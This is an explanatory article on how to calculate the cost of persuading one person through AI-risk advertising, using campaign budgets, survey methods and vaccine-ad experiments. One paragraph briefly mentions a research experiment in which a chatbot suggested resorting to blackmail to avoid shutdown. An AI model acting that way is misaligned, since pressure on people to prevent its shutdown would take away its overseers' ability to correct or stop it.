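# The cost of persuading one person with advertising about AI risk

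## Advertising about AI risk and how its price per person is calculated

Advertising about AI risk is meant to convince the public that advanced artificial intelligence could cause grave harm, even human extinction. Usually it is also meant to convince them that governments should regulate AI or halt some of its development. Most of the buyers are nonprofits, which pay for television spots, online video and sponsored episodes on popular YouTube channels. By 2026, some had budgets in the millions of dollars.

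Donors who fund advertising about AI risk ask what it costs to change one person's mind. The usual measure is the cost per persuaded person, which is the money spent divided by the net number of people who hold the advertised view because of the campaign. The net number subtracts the people the advertising put off from those it won over, and excludes anyone who would have adopted the view anyway. Published estimates range from cents to about $100, so a million dollars would persuade anywhere from ten thousand to several million people, depending on the estimate.

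### Who buys the advertising

One early group, the Campaign for AI Safety, had $2,073.24 in its account, according to its founder Nik Samoylov in *An update on the campaign for AI safety dot org*. QOSHE's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025) reports that by June 2025 a new advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI, could afford a six-figure purchase of advertisements in the Washington area, with two spots written for different political audiences.

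On 9 February 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014 that works on extreme risks from technology, launched a campaign called Protect What's Human in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with an initial six- or seven-figure sum for each state. The institute's announcement, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026), said the campaign "could spend up to $8 million". News reports tended to drop the "up to"; Combs, in *'Protect what's human'*, described an $8 million advertising blitz. The price per person is calculated from money spent, and $8 million is the most the campaign might spend. Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to ‘protect what’s human’* gives a firmer figure for one state, $1.2 million for television, streaming and online ads in North Carolina.

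The ads are gentle. One, titled "Hands", shows farmers and carpenters at work while a narrator says that hands built America and that the most important intelligence is human. Another 60-second spot is about whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents. The closing text is a call to regulate AI. None of the lines Combs quotes mentions extinction, although FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, spoke to Cardinal & Pine of risks to "the human race as a whole". Someone persuaded by "Hands" has become more supportive of regulation but may have no opinion on whether AI could kill everyone.

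FLI also aimed to do more than change public opinion. Hardin wrote of rallying people across the country and showing how far policymakers stood from their constituents, and Cardinal & Pine described the target as state lawmakers. If an advertisement frightens a legislator without changing voters' views, the cost per persuaded person will not reflect that effect.

Safety groups have started paying people who already have an audience. For about a decade, wealthy donors had put hundreds of millions of dollars into nonprofits and grants meant to make elite institutions take AI risk seriously. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described the move into social video as a "strategy shift" and gave the example of ControlAI, a British nonprofit. All the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views between them in 2025 and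 the first months of 2026. A single paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. ControlAI was paying for audiences that the creators had spent years building. The view counts are given without the fees, so even a cost per view can't be calculated from them.

FLI has a similar programme, a digital media accelerator that has funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on the condition that 60% of their output during that time dealt with AI's effects on society. These sponsors have less control over the message than someone who writes a television script. Some of the sponsored videos leave out the direst forecasts, and Hank Green, the YouTube star behind the SciShow episode, told the newspaper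 that he leans toward thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

The most recent and bluntest campaign comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked mainly on technical research from 2000 to about 2022. It has since shifted to raising an alarm about the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human (MIRI, 2025). In November 2026 it released a film and a petition site, *Do not accept*, based on the idea that AI companies have signed the public up to terms nobody agreed to, including that the technology "will very likely kill everyone". The site does not list a budget. In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) passed on a trade report that MIRI planned cinema showings and outdoor advertising in New York, but doubted that the film would convince anyone new to the subject. rcc argued that the film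 never defines superintelligence or explains why it would lead to extinction, so it only stirs up emotion about extinction being bad, which viewers already believed. Another reader, Caleb Biddulph, replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea of AI killing everyone. Both could be right about different viewers, but neither had data, which the kind of experiment described below could provide.

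Nobody seems to have published a total for all advertising about AI risk. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports spending on ads made with AI, not ads about its risks. Groups that favour AI safety rules have spent tens of millions of dollars on elections, but their ads are meant to elect candidates, and many never mention AI.

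Other organizations are advertising to the same public. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the industry group Build American AI was preparing a multimillion-dollar ad campaign advocating federal rules in place of state ones. Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) reported a further $100 million effort to promote the administration's pro-AI programme. By contrast, the AI developer Anthropic ran a commercial in July 2026 about asking hard questions. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, interpreted it as hinting that the technology could be lethal.

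### Why donors want a price

AI safety has more funding than it used to, and groups in the field are seeking large sums. Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). ControlAI's leaders, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, ask for $50 million a year in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*.

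Advertising is one of the few ways to spend money at this rate. A research funder has to find researchers, read proposals and wait for people to leave their old jobs, while an ad buyer needs a finished film and a way to pay. Public First Action opened its $15 million project in support of Republican lawmakers with more than $7 million in advertising, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. That initial advertising amount is nearly all of FLI's ceiling.

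The market is also unlikely to run out of advertising space. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) put reported spending on political advertising in the 2026 US midterms at more than $11 billion. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), which used a different count, put the total past $7 billion in late October. FLI's $8 million is around a thousandth of either total, so a donor could pay for ten campaigns of that size and still account for only about 1% of spending.

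The price per person matters because large sums can be spent on advertising easily. A very large donor could do a lot of good quickly if the price is low and stays low as spending rises, but could quickly lose a fortune with little to show for it if the price is high. The donor can't tell which is the case from view counts or their own reaction to the film.

### The terms

An impression is one showing of an advertisement to one person, whether or not the person pays attention. A television spot that plays while the viewer is in the kitchen counts as an impression, and so does a video that autoplays on a phone with the sound off. If one person is shown an advertisement three times, that counts as three impressions.

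Sellers quote the price of advertising per thousand impressions. This price is called CPM, short for "cost per mille" (*mille* is Latin for thousand). At a CPM of $20, one impression costs two cents.

Impressions and views measure delivery, but they are easily mistaken for a measure of persuasion. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer about a video on an experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped. Spartz then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. The view count doesn't show what viewers believed after watching, or whether they already believed it.

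Researchers measure a message's effect on opinion with a randomized experiment. They randomly choose who in a pool of people gets the message, and the rest are the control group. Random assignment means the two groups start out alike on average in age, politics, prior worry about AI and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If the groups later give different answers, the message is the likely cause. Chance can also produce a difference, but statisticians can estimate how large a difference chance alone would typically produce.

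A control group is especially useful for advertising about AI risk, because other things also change people's opinions of AI. Suppose a campaign polled a state in January, advertised from February to June, polled again in July and found that support for regulation had risen four points. During those months, people would also have seen the news, the industry's advertising and perhaps a chatbot doing part of their job. Combs noted that polls already showed Americans growing more anxious about AI when FLI's ads first ran. A control group is exposed to all the same influences except the campaign, so the change in its answers shows how far opinion would have moved anyway. If support rose by 3.8 points in the control group and by 4 points among people who got the ads, the ads account for 0.2 points.

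The percentage-point effect is the share of people holding a view among those shown a message, minus the share among comparable people who were not shown it. A rise from 40% to 42% is an effect of two percentage points, but it is also a 5% increase in the number of supporters, and a press release may report the larger figure.

Small effects are hard to measure. When opinion is split about evenly and each person answers one yes-or-no question, researchers need roughly 500,000 people in each group to reduce the margin of error to 0.2 percentage points. Better designs, such as surveying the same people before and after the advertising, need fewer people, but an ordinary opinion poll of a thousand is too small to detect an effect of this size.

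### The formula

Suppose a campaign reaches some number of people, N, and shows each of them the ad the same number of times. Its cost is N, times the impressions per person, times the price of one impression, which is the CPM divided by 1,000. The number of people it persuades is N times the effect. Divide the cost by the number persuaded, and N cancels:

cost per persuaded person = (CPM / 1,000) × impressions per person / effect

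The calculation uses the effect as a fraction, so 0.2 percentage points becomes 0.002. In a hypothetical example, the CPM is $20, each person sees the ad once, and the effect is 0.2 percentage points. One impression costs $0.02, so persuading one person costs $0.02 divided by 0.002, or $10. Equivalently, showing the ad once to 100,000 people costs $2,000 and persuades 0.2% of them, which is 200 people at $10 each.

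Because N cancels out, the price per person is the same for a campaign of any size, as long as the CPM and the effect stay constant as the campaign grows. They probably won't, because a sensible buyer starts with the people who are cheapest to reach and easiest to persuade. Later money goes to reaching the rest, or to showing the first group the same film again.

The price is also very sensitive to the ad's effect, because the calculation divides by the effect, which is small. At a $20 CPM and one impression per person, an effect of one percentage point gives a price of $2 per person persuaded, and an effect of 0.05 points gives $40. An effect of zero gives no finite price, and if the ad puts off more people than it persuades, the donor has paid for a net loss of support. CPMs vary too, but a buyer can look up the price of an impression before paying. The effect has to be measured in an experiment,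 and the 500,000 people are there to distinguish an effect of 0.05 points from one of a full point.

The number of impressions per person can change the cost of persuading someone several-fold. At the invented CPM of $20, FLI's $1.2 million North Carolina budget would buy 60 million impressions, or five to six for each of the state's roughly 11 million residents. If every impression adds another 0.2 percentage points of persuasion, the campaign persuades 120,000 people at $10 each. If only the first impression has any effect, it persuades 22,000 people at about $55 each. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, but an experiment that shows each participant an ad only once can't determine where.

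A price calculated this way still needs three corrections. The first is the field discount, which is needed because many of the available effects come from survey experiments, in which researchers recruit participants, make sure they see the message and question them soon after. The discount is the fraction of such an effect expected to remain when the same message runs as a real advertisement that people are free to ignore. The second is retention, the share of the immediate effect still measurable at a later date. The third is for the value of a changed opinion, since a person who now tells a pollster that AI needs regulating may never act on that view.

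## What counts as a persuaded person

A campaign has persuaded someone if that person holds the advertised view on a stated date and would not have held it without the campaign. Nobody can check what a particular person would have believed without the campaign, so no campaign can list the people it persuaded.

Under this definition, the buyer must still decide which view counts, which survey answer shows that someone holds it, and when to ask. These decisions can change the calculated cost per person persuaded tenfold, even if the ads' effect on people is the same.

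### Net and gross changes

Suppose 100 people see an ad in favour of regulating AI. Before the ad, 40 of them supported regulation. Afterwards, 41 do.

| | Support it after | Do not support it after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported it before | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Did not support it before | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 41 | 59 | 100 |

Six people adopted the ad's view and five abandoned it. At the invented CPM of $20, showing the ad once to 100 people costs $2. That is 33 cents per person if the campaign counts all six who adopted the view, or $2 if it counts only the net gain of one person.

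The $2 figure is better because people answer survey questions inconsistently. If you ask 100 people the same question twice, ten minutes apart, a few will switch in each direction because they were unsure, misread the question or clicked at random, so a gross count would be above zero even if nobody had seen the ad. If five people in an unexposed control group also switched each way, the ad should be credited with persuading one person, not six.

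An experiment that measures an ad's net effect can miss the people it turned into opponents. Out of a hundred viewers, a frightening film might convince six and strike five others as hysterical. Its measured effect would be one percentage point, the same as for a film that won over one person and lost no one. The difference doesn't matter to a politician who looks only at polls, but it matters to a group that hopes to pass a law with votes from both parties, because the first film made five opponents. Researchers can partly detect such losses by checking whether the ad moved, say, Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions.

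### A point on a scale and a person

Many surveys have people answer with a number between 0 and 100 instead of a yes or no. A rise in the average answer doesn't show how many people were persuaded. Among 100 people, the average rises by one point if an ad moves everyone up one point, or if it moves one person from 0 to 100 and leaves the other 99 unchanged.

Whether a one-point rise on a 100-point scale amounts to one persuaded person in 100 depends on where people started. If anyone who answers above 50 counts as holding the view, a one-point rise adds only the people who had answered exactly 50. That is about one person in 100 if answers are spread evenly along the scale. But people like round numbers. If 20 of the 100 had answered 50, the same rise produces 20 persuaded people, and if everyone had answered 10 or 90, it produces none.

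A move from 10 to 11 on a survey scale probably doesn't change what a person says or does. It might make the next message slightly more likely to succeed, but that would need separate evidence. Calculating the cost per persuaded person requires a yes-or-no question, or a cut-off chosen before the results come in. The average shift is worth reporting too, but converting between the two measures requires knowing how the answers were distributed.

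### Awareness, belief, concern, support and salience

Someone can be aware of an idea without believing it. In Pew Research Center (2025) surveys, the share of Americans who said they had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025. Many of them may have heard about chatbots but not about the risk of extinction.

Belief means thinking that a claim is true or likely, and concern means being troubled by it. The share of people counted as concerned depends heavily on the cut-off. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports the polling firm's summer 2025 survey of 1,509 US adults, in which 69% were at least "somewhat" concerned about AI dominating humans, but only 41% were "very" or "extremely" concerned.

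People can also support a policy without being concerned. In the research behind Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), respondents backed six policies, including incident reporting by AI companies and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Frightening people may therefore win little new support for regulation, because many of those who are frightened already support it. An ad could raise concern by five points but barely raise support, and its cost per persuaded person would then be far lower if the buyer measured concern rather than support.

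Salience is how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered US voters. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. The 25% in the title thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. That leaves about 2% of voters who thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, or roughly one in 13 of those who thought extinction likely.

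That ratio makes a large difference to the price. If an ad creates new believers at $10 each, and they are like the existing ones, a believer who also ranks AI as a top issue costs around $135. The 2% is a difference between two rounded numbers, so the true figure could easily be $100 or $200, but it is far above $10.

Some campaigners conclude that they should advertise a danger other than existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 short messages, four at a time, and pick the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The test shows which messages people think would move them, relative to the others on the screen. It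 had no comparison group that saw no messages, so it can't show whether any of them, including the top and bottom ones, persuades people.

### Whether awareness is rising while concern falls

Two claims about public opinion on AI risk seem to conflict. One is that 24% of Americans now name AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of human extinction, more than three times the share in 2022. The other, which circulated in 2026, is that the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible AI, found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. If both are right, years of warnings have made people more familiar with the danger but less worried about it.

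The 24% comes from Otto, of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about extinction risks, mostly through newspapers and other traditional media. The survey asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, from most to least probable. People counted as aware if they listed AI, "robots" or "computers", but not if they listed only "technology". The share who counted as aware rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest round.

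The question is a reasonable test of whether AI comes to mind when people think about extinction, but a poor test of what they believe about the risk. Someone who lists AI third, after an asteroid and a nuclear war, may think all three very unlikely, while someone who fears AI but fears three other things more counts as unaware. The 300 participants came from Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to answer surveys, so they do not represent Americans in general. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about five points. Otto calls the method rough, notes that some participants gave careless or contradictory answers, and puts little weight on the 24% by itself. The upward trend is more believable because each survey asked the same question of the same kind of sample.

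The fall in concern is harder to believe. The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025 for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). Its press release listed the main findings, and a halving of concern about loss of control was not among them. Four months later, Trippenbach and colleagues, two of them from Seismic, cited the same survey as evidence that such concern was "holding steady" at around 60%. They acknowledged that polls on AI harms in general were mixed, with some showing a decline. But they were arguing that warnings about extinction had failed to mobilize the public, and a collapse in concern would have been their best evidence.

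A single round of fieldwork cannot show a trend, so the fall from 67% to 36% must come from comparing Seismic's survey with an earlier one. A change in the wording or the cut-off could account for most of the gap. Verasight's figure, for example, drops from 69% to 41% when the "somewhat concerned" are left out, even though no time has passed. This explanation of the Seismic figure is only a guess, but until someone produces two surveys that asked the same question, the fall shouldn't go into any estimate of what advertising can do.

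Better trend data come from Rethink Priorities, which surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025 for *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*. The survey found more worry about AI than in 2023, but only marginally more than in mid-2024. Most people still worried "only a little bit" (37%) or "not at all" (19%). Awareness has therefore probably risen a lot and concern a little, but neither trend shows how much any campaign contributed.

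### The Existential Risk Observatory's media studies

The Existential Risk Observatory has tried to measure its effect on opinion since its early days, and its results imply a cost per person persuaded at the very bottom of the published range. Its *Paper Summary* describes a study by Alexia Georgiadis of 500 American and Dutch adults, in ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading one article or watching one video about AI and extinction, and there was no control group. The items included a short explainer from Vox, a CNN segment on Stephen Hawking's warnings and a video of Elon Musk.

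Georgiadis counted participants as more aware if they added AI to their list of three extinction events or moved it up the list. By this measure, 40% became more aware on average, with a range from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. Participants also estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century, and the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

Among the same 500 people, the media items persuaded 40 in every 100 by the list, but about seven in every 100 if 100 points on the probability scale count as one person. A buyer who used the list would therefore report a price per persuaded person about one-sixth as high as a buyer who used the scale.

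When scoring individual participants, Georgiadis counted only rises in their probability estimates and recorded a fall as no effect. A reader of the summary objected that this hid any harm the articles did and counted a tiny rise the same as a huge one. The Observatory replied that the full paper also covers average changes. Those averages subtract the falls from the rises, but the 40% figure ignores the falls, and figures like it later went into the group's totals.

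In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans, again with 50 people per item and no control group. An Economist piece made 52% of the people who saw it more aware. The figure was 48% each for items from CNBC and CNN and for a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, and about 30% for two Fox News items. This time participants also rated their concern from 0 to 10. Their ratings rose by 1.5 points for The Economist and CNN and by 0.7 for the Fox News video.

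The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade better. That may be true, but with 50 people per item, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 14 points, and chance could produce much of the ranking. Trust in the outlet also can't explain why one Time article, by Yudkowsky, raised the average estimate of extinction risk by 11 points while another, by Barten and Yampolskiy, raised it by about 4.

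The share of people who listed AI before reading the study's articles rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023. (The Observatory reported this as 178% growth, but it is 78%.) ChatGPT had come out at the end of November 2022. An advertiser running a campaign in those months without a control group could have credited the campaign with the whole rise.

Neither study followed up with its participants. The Observatory's founder has nonetheless given an average "persistent conversion rate" of 22%, meaning the share of people who changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk and kept their new view. The summary of Georgiadis's study cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted. Half of 40% is 20%, so the 22% is probably an immediate rate cut in half based on other people's research. The rate at which opinions fade needs to be measured, and it may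 vary widely between messages.

### How the price comes out at a few cents

The founder has also estimated that the group converted around 1.8 million people in total and that each dollar bought 254 minutes of readers' attention. The attention estimate assumes that a reader spends 57 seconds on a short article and 123 seconds on a long one. Minutes of attention are an alternative measure of this kind of work, but combined with the conversion rate they also give a cost per person.

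At 123 seconds (2.05 minutes) per reading of a long article, a dollar buys 254 / 2.05, or about 124 readings. If 22% of those readers are persuaded, that is 27 people per dollar, or 3.7 cents each. At the same rate, a dollar spent on a short article buys 267 readings and persuades 59 people, at 1.7 cents each. Published estimates go up to about $100 per person, several thousand times as much.

At 1.7 to 3.7 cents each, 1.8 million converts would have cost between $31,000 and $66,000, or $8,000 to $17,000 a year over the about four years of work the founder was describing. That is less than one full-time salary, for a group that was getting articles into major newspapers and running its own surveys. The total probably leaves out some unpaid or separately funded work. But even if the real cost was ten times higher, each convert would have cost only 17 to 37 cents, so missing costs explain just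 a small part of the gap.

The low price could be partly genuine, because newspapers don't charge for the opinion pieces they accept, while advertisers pay for every thousand impressions. If a staff member can write an article in a week and get it into a magazine with millions of readers, the cost per reader is tiny.

The founder concedes that the view counts are based mostly on circulation figures and may be high. Circulation is the number of copies or subscribers, and most people who buy a newspaper don't read any given article in it. The 22% comes from people who were paid to read the article and answered questions right afterwards. Applying that rate to the full circulation assumes that everyone counted read the article as closely as the paid participants did.

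The survey questions are also leading. Participants list three ways humanity might go extinct, read an article on how AI might do it, and then list three ways again. They can write "AI" the second time without having changed their minds, because they have just read about it. Participants who can guess what the researchers hope to see may also give that answer to please them, which psychologists call a demand effect. A control group that read about something else would not have fixed this, since its members would have had nothing to guess. Nobody measured how much of the 40% came from the reminder or the demand effect.

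Modest corrections can raise the cost per persuaded person a lot because they multiply. Suppose only one in ten of the counted readers read the article, and the lasting net effect on those who did was two points instead of 22. Both numbers are invented, but neither is unreasonable. The first multiplies the cost by 10 and the second by 11, which raises it from 1.7 to 3.7 cents to roughly $2 to $4. That is still the cost of getting one person to list AI among three dangers, which is a good deal less than getting them to support a law.

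### A book talk and four short texts

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Its co-author Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the answers of 89 people who took an anonymous survey before and after the event. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

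The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the survey offered only seven ranges, and these figures are the midpoints of neighbouring ones, so the median moved up by a single range. Most people (61%) didn't change their answers. The average rose by about 6 points, and the share who put the risk at 40% or higher rose from 57% to 65%. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 went up and 6 went down, so the share persuaded could be reported as 33% of the group (gross) or 26% (net).

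The audience was also unusual. Its members had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with that title, and 93% already agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That share had little room to rise, and it was 96% afterwards. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection, and that people may have felt social pressure to give a higher number after hearing about the danger for an hour. Their most useful finding for an advertiser is that people new to the subject shifted the most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. These groups are small, but the general public is much more like the newcomers than the experts.

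In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson tested something closer to an advertisement by giving 100 people one of four short texts on AI risk. Twenty were friends and family, and Wilson recruited the other 80 through Prolific at a total cost of $125.71. The survey took about three minutes. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, 2% said they were less concerned, and about 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

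Wilson did not ask participants for their opinion before the reading, but asked them afterwards whether the text had changed it. The possible answers were "less concerned", "no change" and three grades of "more concerned", so random answers would have shown more concern 60% of the time. At $1.57 per Prolific participant, and with 79% reporting more concern, the pilot cost about $2 per "convert". But this figure comes from paying people to read a text, which advertisers cannot do through ads.

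Wilson assigned the four texts at random, so the comparison between them is fair even without an unexposed group. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest, with an average rise in concern of 1.88 on a scale where 3 meant "much more concerned", compared with 1.24 for an explanation of how AI systems take their goals literally. With only 25 readers per text, chance could easily account for differences of that size.

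Studies like these can show whether people understand a message and whether it backfires badly. With larger samples, they could also identify the best of several messages. When the two sets of questions are minutes apart, the news can't have changed anyone's mind in between, so the lack of a control group matters less than it would in a campaign lasting months. A control group that answered twice would still show how much answers change on their own. Respondents' urge to please is harder to remove. One way is to ask the questions days later, in a survey that appears unrelated to the message, and to include people who never saw it.

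## What large experiments say an advertisement achieves

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, offers advertisers a similar test. It withholds an ad from a random group of users, then asks people in both groups a question 4 to 48 hours after they saw the ad or would have seen it. The question appears separately from the ad, so people have less reason to give the answer the advertiser wants.

Public health organizations used this test heavily when COVID-19 vaccines came out. *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions on COVID-19 Attitudes and Beliefs* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2022) pooled 819 of the tests, which 174 organizations ran between December 2020 and November 2021. The organizations spent $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people. On average, their ads raised the share of people giving the hoped-for answer by 0.55 percentage points from a baseline of 55.7%, a relative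 increase of about 1%. The ads cost $3.41 per person persuaded.

### Where the $3.41 comes from

Advertisers on Facebook bid for space in each user's feed. When a vaccine ad won the bidding, Meta sent it if the user was in the treatment group and held it back if the user was in the control group. Users in both groups could then get the poll, so the test compares people whom the campaign was about to reach.

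The two polled groups aren't perfectly matched. People in the treatment group who scrolled past without seeing the ad got no poll, but control users who would have scrolled past could still get one. The polled control group may therefore contain more fast scrollers, who may also think differently about vaccines. The researchers adjusted for age, gender and Meta's predictions of how likely each user was to answer the poll. Without Meta's predictions, the estimated effect falls to 0.44 points and the cost rises to about $4.30.

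Most of the questions had four graded answers, and the top two counted as favourable. Someone therefore counted as persuaded if they went from thinking a vaccine "barely important" to "somewhat important", but not if they went from "somewhat" to "very".

The organizations spent $39.4 million on vaccine ads that reached 2.1 billion people, or about 1.9 cents per person, including repeat showings. The ads persuaded 0.55% of those people, at a cost of about $3.41 each. The cost per person reached is probably this low because the ads ran in nearly every country, and advertising is cheap in many of them. FLI's $1.2 million for North Carolina comes to about 11 cents per resident. If that money reached every resident and the ads worked as well as the average vaccine ad, each persuaded person would cost about $20.

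Many people saw ads from more than one campaign, but Athey and colleagues counted each person once. They also counted changed opinions, so someone who came to think vaccines both safer and more important could count twice. That gives 26.8 million changes at $1.47 each. Donors who see a figure like $1.47 need to know whether it is the cost per person or per opinion.

Three of the four researchers had financial ties to Meta, which sells the advertising, and one was an employee who owned Meta stock. But they included nearly every eligible test on the platform, so no one could leave out the failures. They also needed to pool the tests because a single one, with about 1,900 answers on average, could reliably detect only an effect of around six points, roughly ten times the real average. Of the 819 tests, 99 passed a threshold for statistical significance that about 82 would pass by chance alone.

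### Knowledge is cheap and willingness is expensive

The average of 0.55 points covers seven different questions, and the price depends heavily on which one the advertiser asked.

| What the poll asked about | Effect (percentage points) | Price per person |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing where to get a vaccine | 1.23 | $0.77 |
| Whether people whose opinion you value would approve | 0.81 | $1.00 |
| Whether the vaccine is safe | 0.62 | $3.20 |
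| Whether it is effective | 0.45 (could be chance) | $2.43 |
| Whether it is important | 0.43 | $2.41 |
| Whether the advertiser is a trustworthy source | 0.12 (could be chance) | $11.79 |
| Your own willingness to get vaccinated | 0.10 (could be chance) | $17.14 |

(The prices don't follow the effects exactly because different campaigns, with different costs, asked each question.)

The ads cost 77 cents for each person who learned where to find a vaccine and 22 times as much for each person who became willing to take it, though they may not have increased willingness at all. The effect on willingness may also have been larger than measured, because anyone who answered "I already got vaccinated" counted as not willing, even if an ad had prompted them to get vaccinated.

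An AI safety group should expect its ads to be better at informing people that a bill exists, or that some scientists fear extinction, than at getting them to phone a legislator. Similarly, it is easier for an ad to tell people where a clinic is than to get them to take the vaccine.

*Digital Health Communication and Vaccine Confidence in Mexico*, which analysed the same kind of test for five large campaigns, also found that ads affect memory more than belief. One campaign raised the share of people who remembered the ad by 11.6 points. Perceived importance of vaccination rose by 1.4 to 3.2 points in three of the four campaigns that measured it, and worry about side effects didn't change. Those gains in perceived importance are several times the 0.43-point average in the table. Either some campaigns do much better than average, or five campaigns are too few to tell.

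### Answers and behaviour

Athey and colleagues also estimated that an extra vaccination cost $5.68, which is $3.41 divided by 0.6. The 0.6 comes from a comparison of US counties, in which the vaccination rate was about 0.6 points higher where the share of favourable answers was one point higher. This step is shaky, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because people in a county with favourable answers may have held those views for years, while an ad's effect might wear off before a viewer books an appointment.

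Studies that measured vaccination directly have mostly found smaller effects. UNICEF's persuasive Facebook posts in Ukraine, India and Pakistan made no difference to vaccination coverage, according to *Persuasive COVID-19 vaccination campaigns on Facebook and nationwide vaccination coverage*. The posts ran in early 2022, when many of the people who were easy to convince had already been vaccinated. *Randomised experimental evaluation of a social media campaign to promote COVID-19 vaccination* reports that a campaign in Nigeria reduced hesitancy and strengthened people's sense that others approved of vaccination, but that the rise in vaccinations could have been due to chance.

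*How to Increase Vaccine Uptake Using Trump*, a YouTube experiment by Larsen and colleagues, had an unusually low cost of about $1 per extra vaccination in selected US counties, according to Athey and colleagues. It is only one experiment, but it suggests that the right messenger can make an ad far cheaper per result.

Ads can also change behaviour when they ask people to do something specific soon. Before Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020, doctors and nurses recorded short videos urging people to stay at home. Breza and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel*, showed the videos in 75% of ZIP codes in some counties and 25% in others. Phone location data showed that the distance people travelled in the three days before each holiday was about one percentage point lower in the heavily advertised counties. The full effect may be about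 twice as large, since the other counties got some of the ads too. But the share of people who left home on the holiday was the same in both groups, so some people apparently made shorter trips instead of staying at home.

### Advertisements for candidates

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) reviewed 40 field experiments and ran nine of their own. Their best estimate is that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election.

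Contact within two months of election day moved an average of 0.13% of voters, or about one in 800. The 95% interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.29 to +0.55 percentage points. The top of that range equals the average effect of the vaccine ads, so the two findings don't contradict each other. They seem to partly because half a percentage point is a poor return on sending someone to knock on doors but can be a good return on an ad that costs two cents per person.

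Most of the 49 experiments tested door-to-door visits, phone calls and mail. Of the 29 estimates behind the one-in-800 figure, only two were for online ads and two for television. Kalla and Broockman's best guess for advertising is also zero, but they say there is less evidence for it.

Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) used election results to test online ads in *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice?* In late October 2018, a Democratic-leaning political committee spent $60,000 on two gun-control ads on Facebook and Instagram in four Florida congressional districts. One showed teachers with handguns on their hips, and the other showed a student texting his mother during a school lockdown. Both attacked the Republican Party, and neither named a candidate. The researchers randomly chose which ZIP codes got the ads, then compared election results, adjusting for each precinct's past votes.

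The Democratic share of the vote was 0.04 percentage points lower where the ads ran, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.85 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.7 to +1.6 points.

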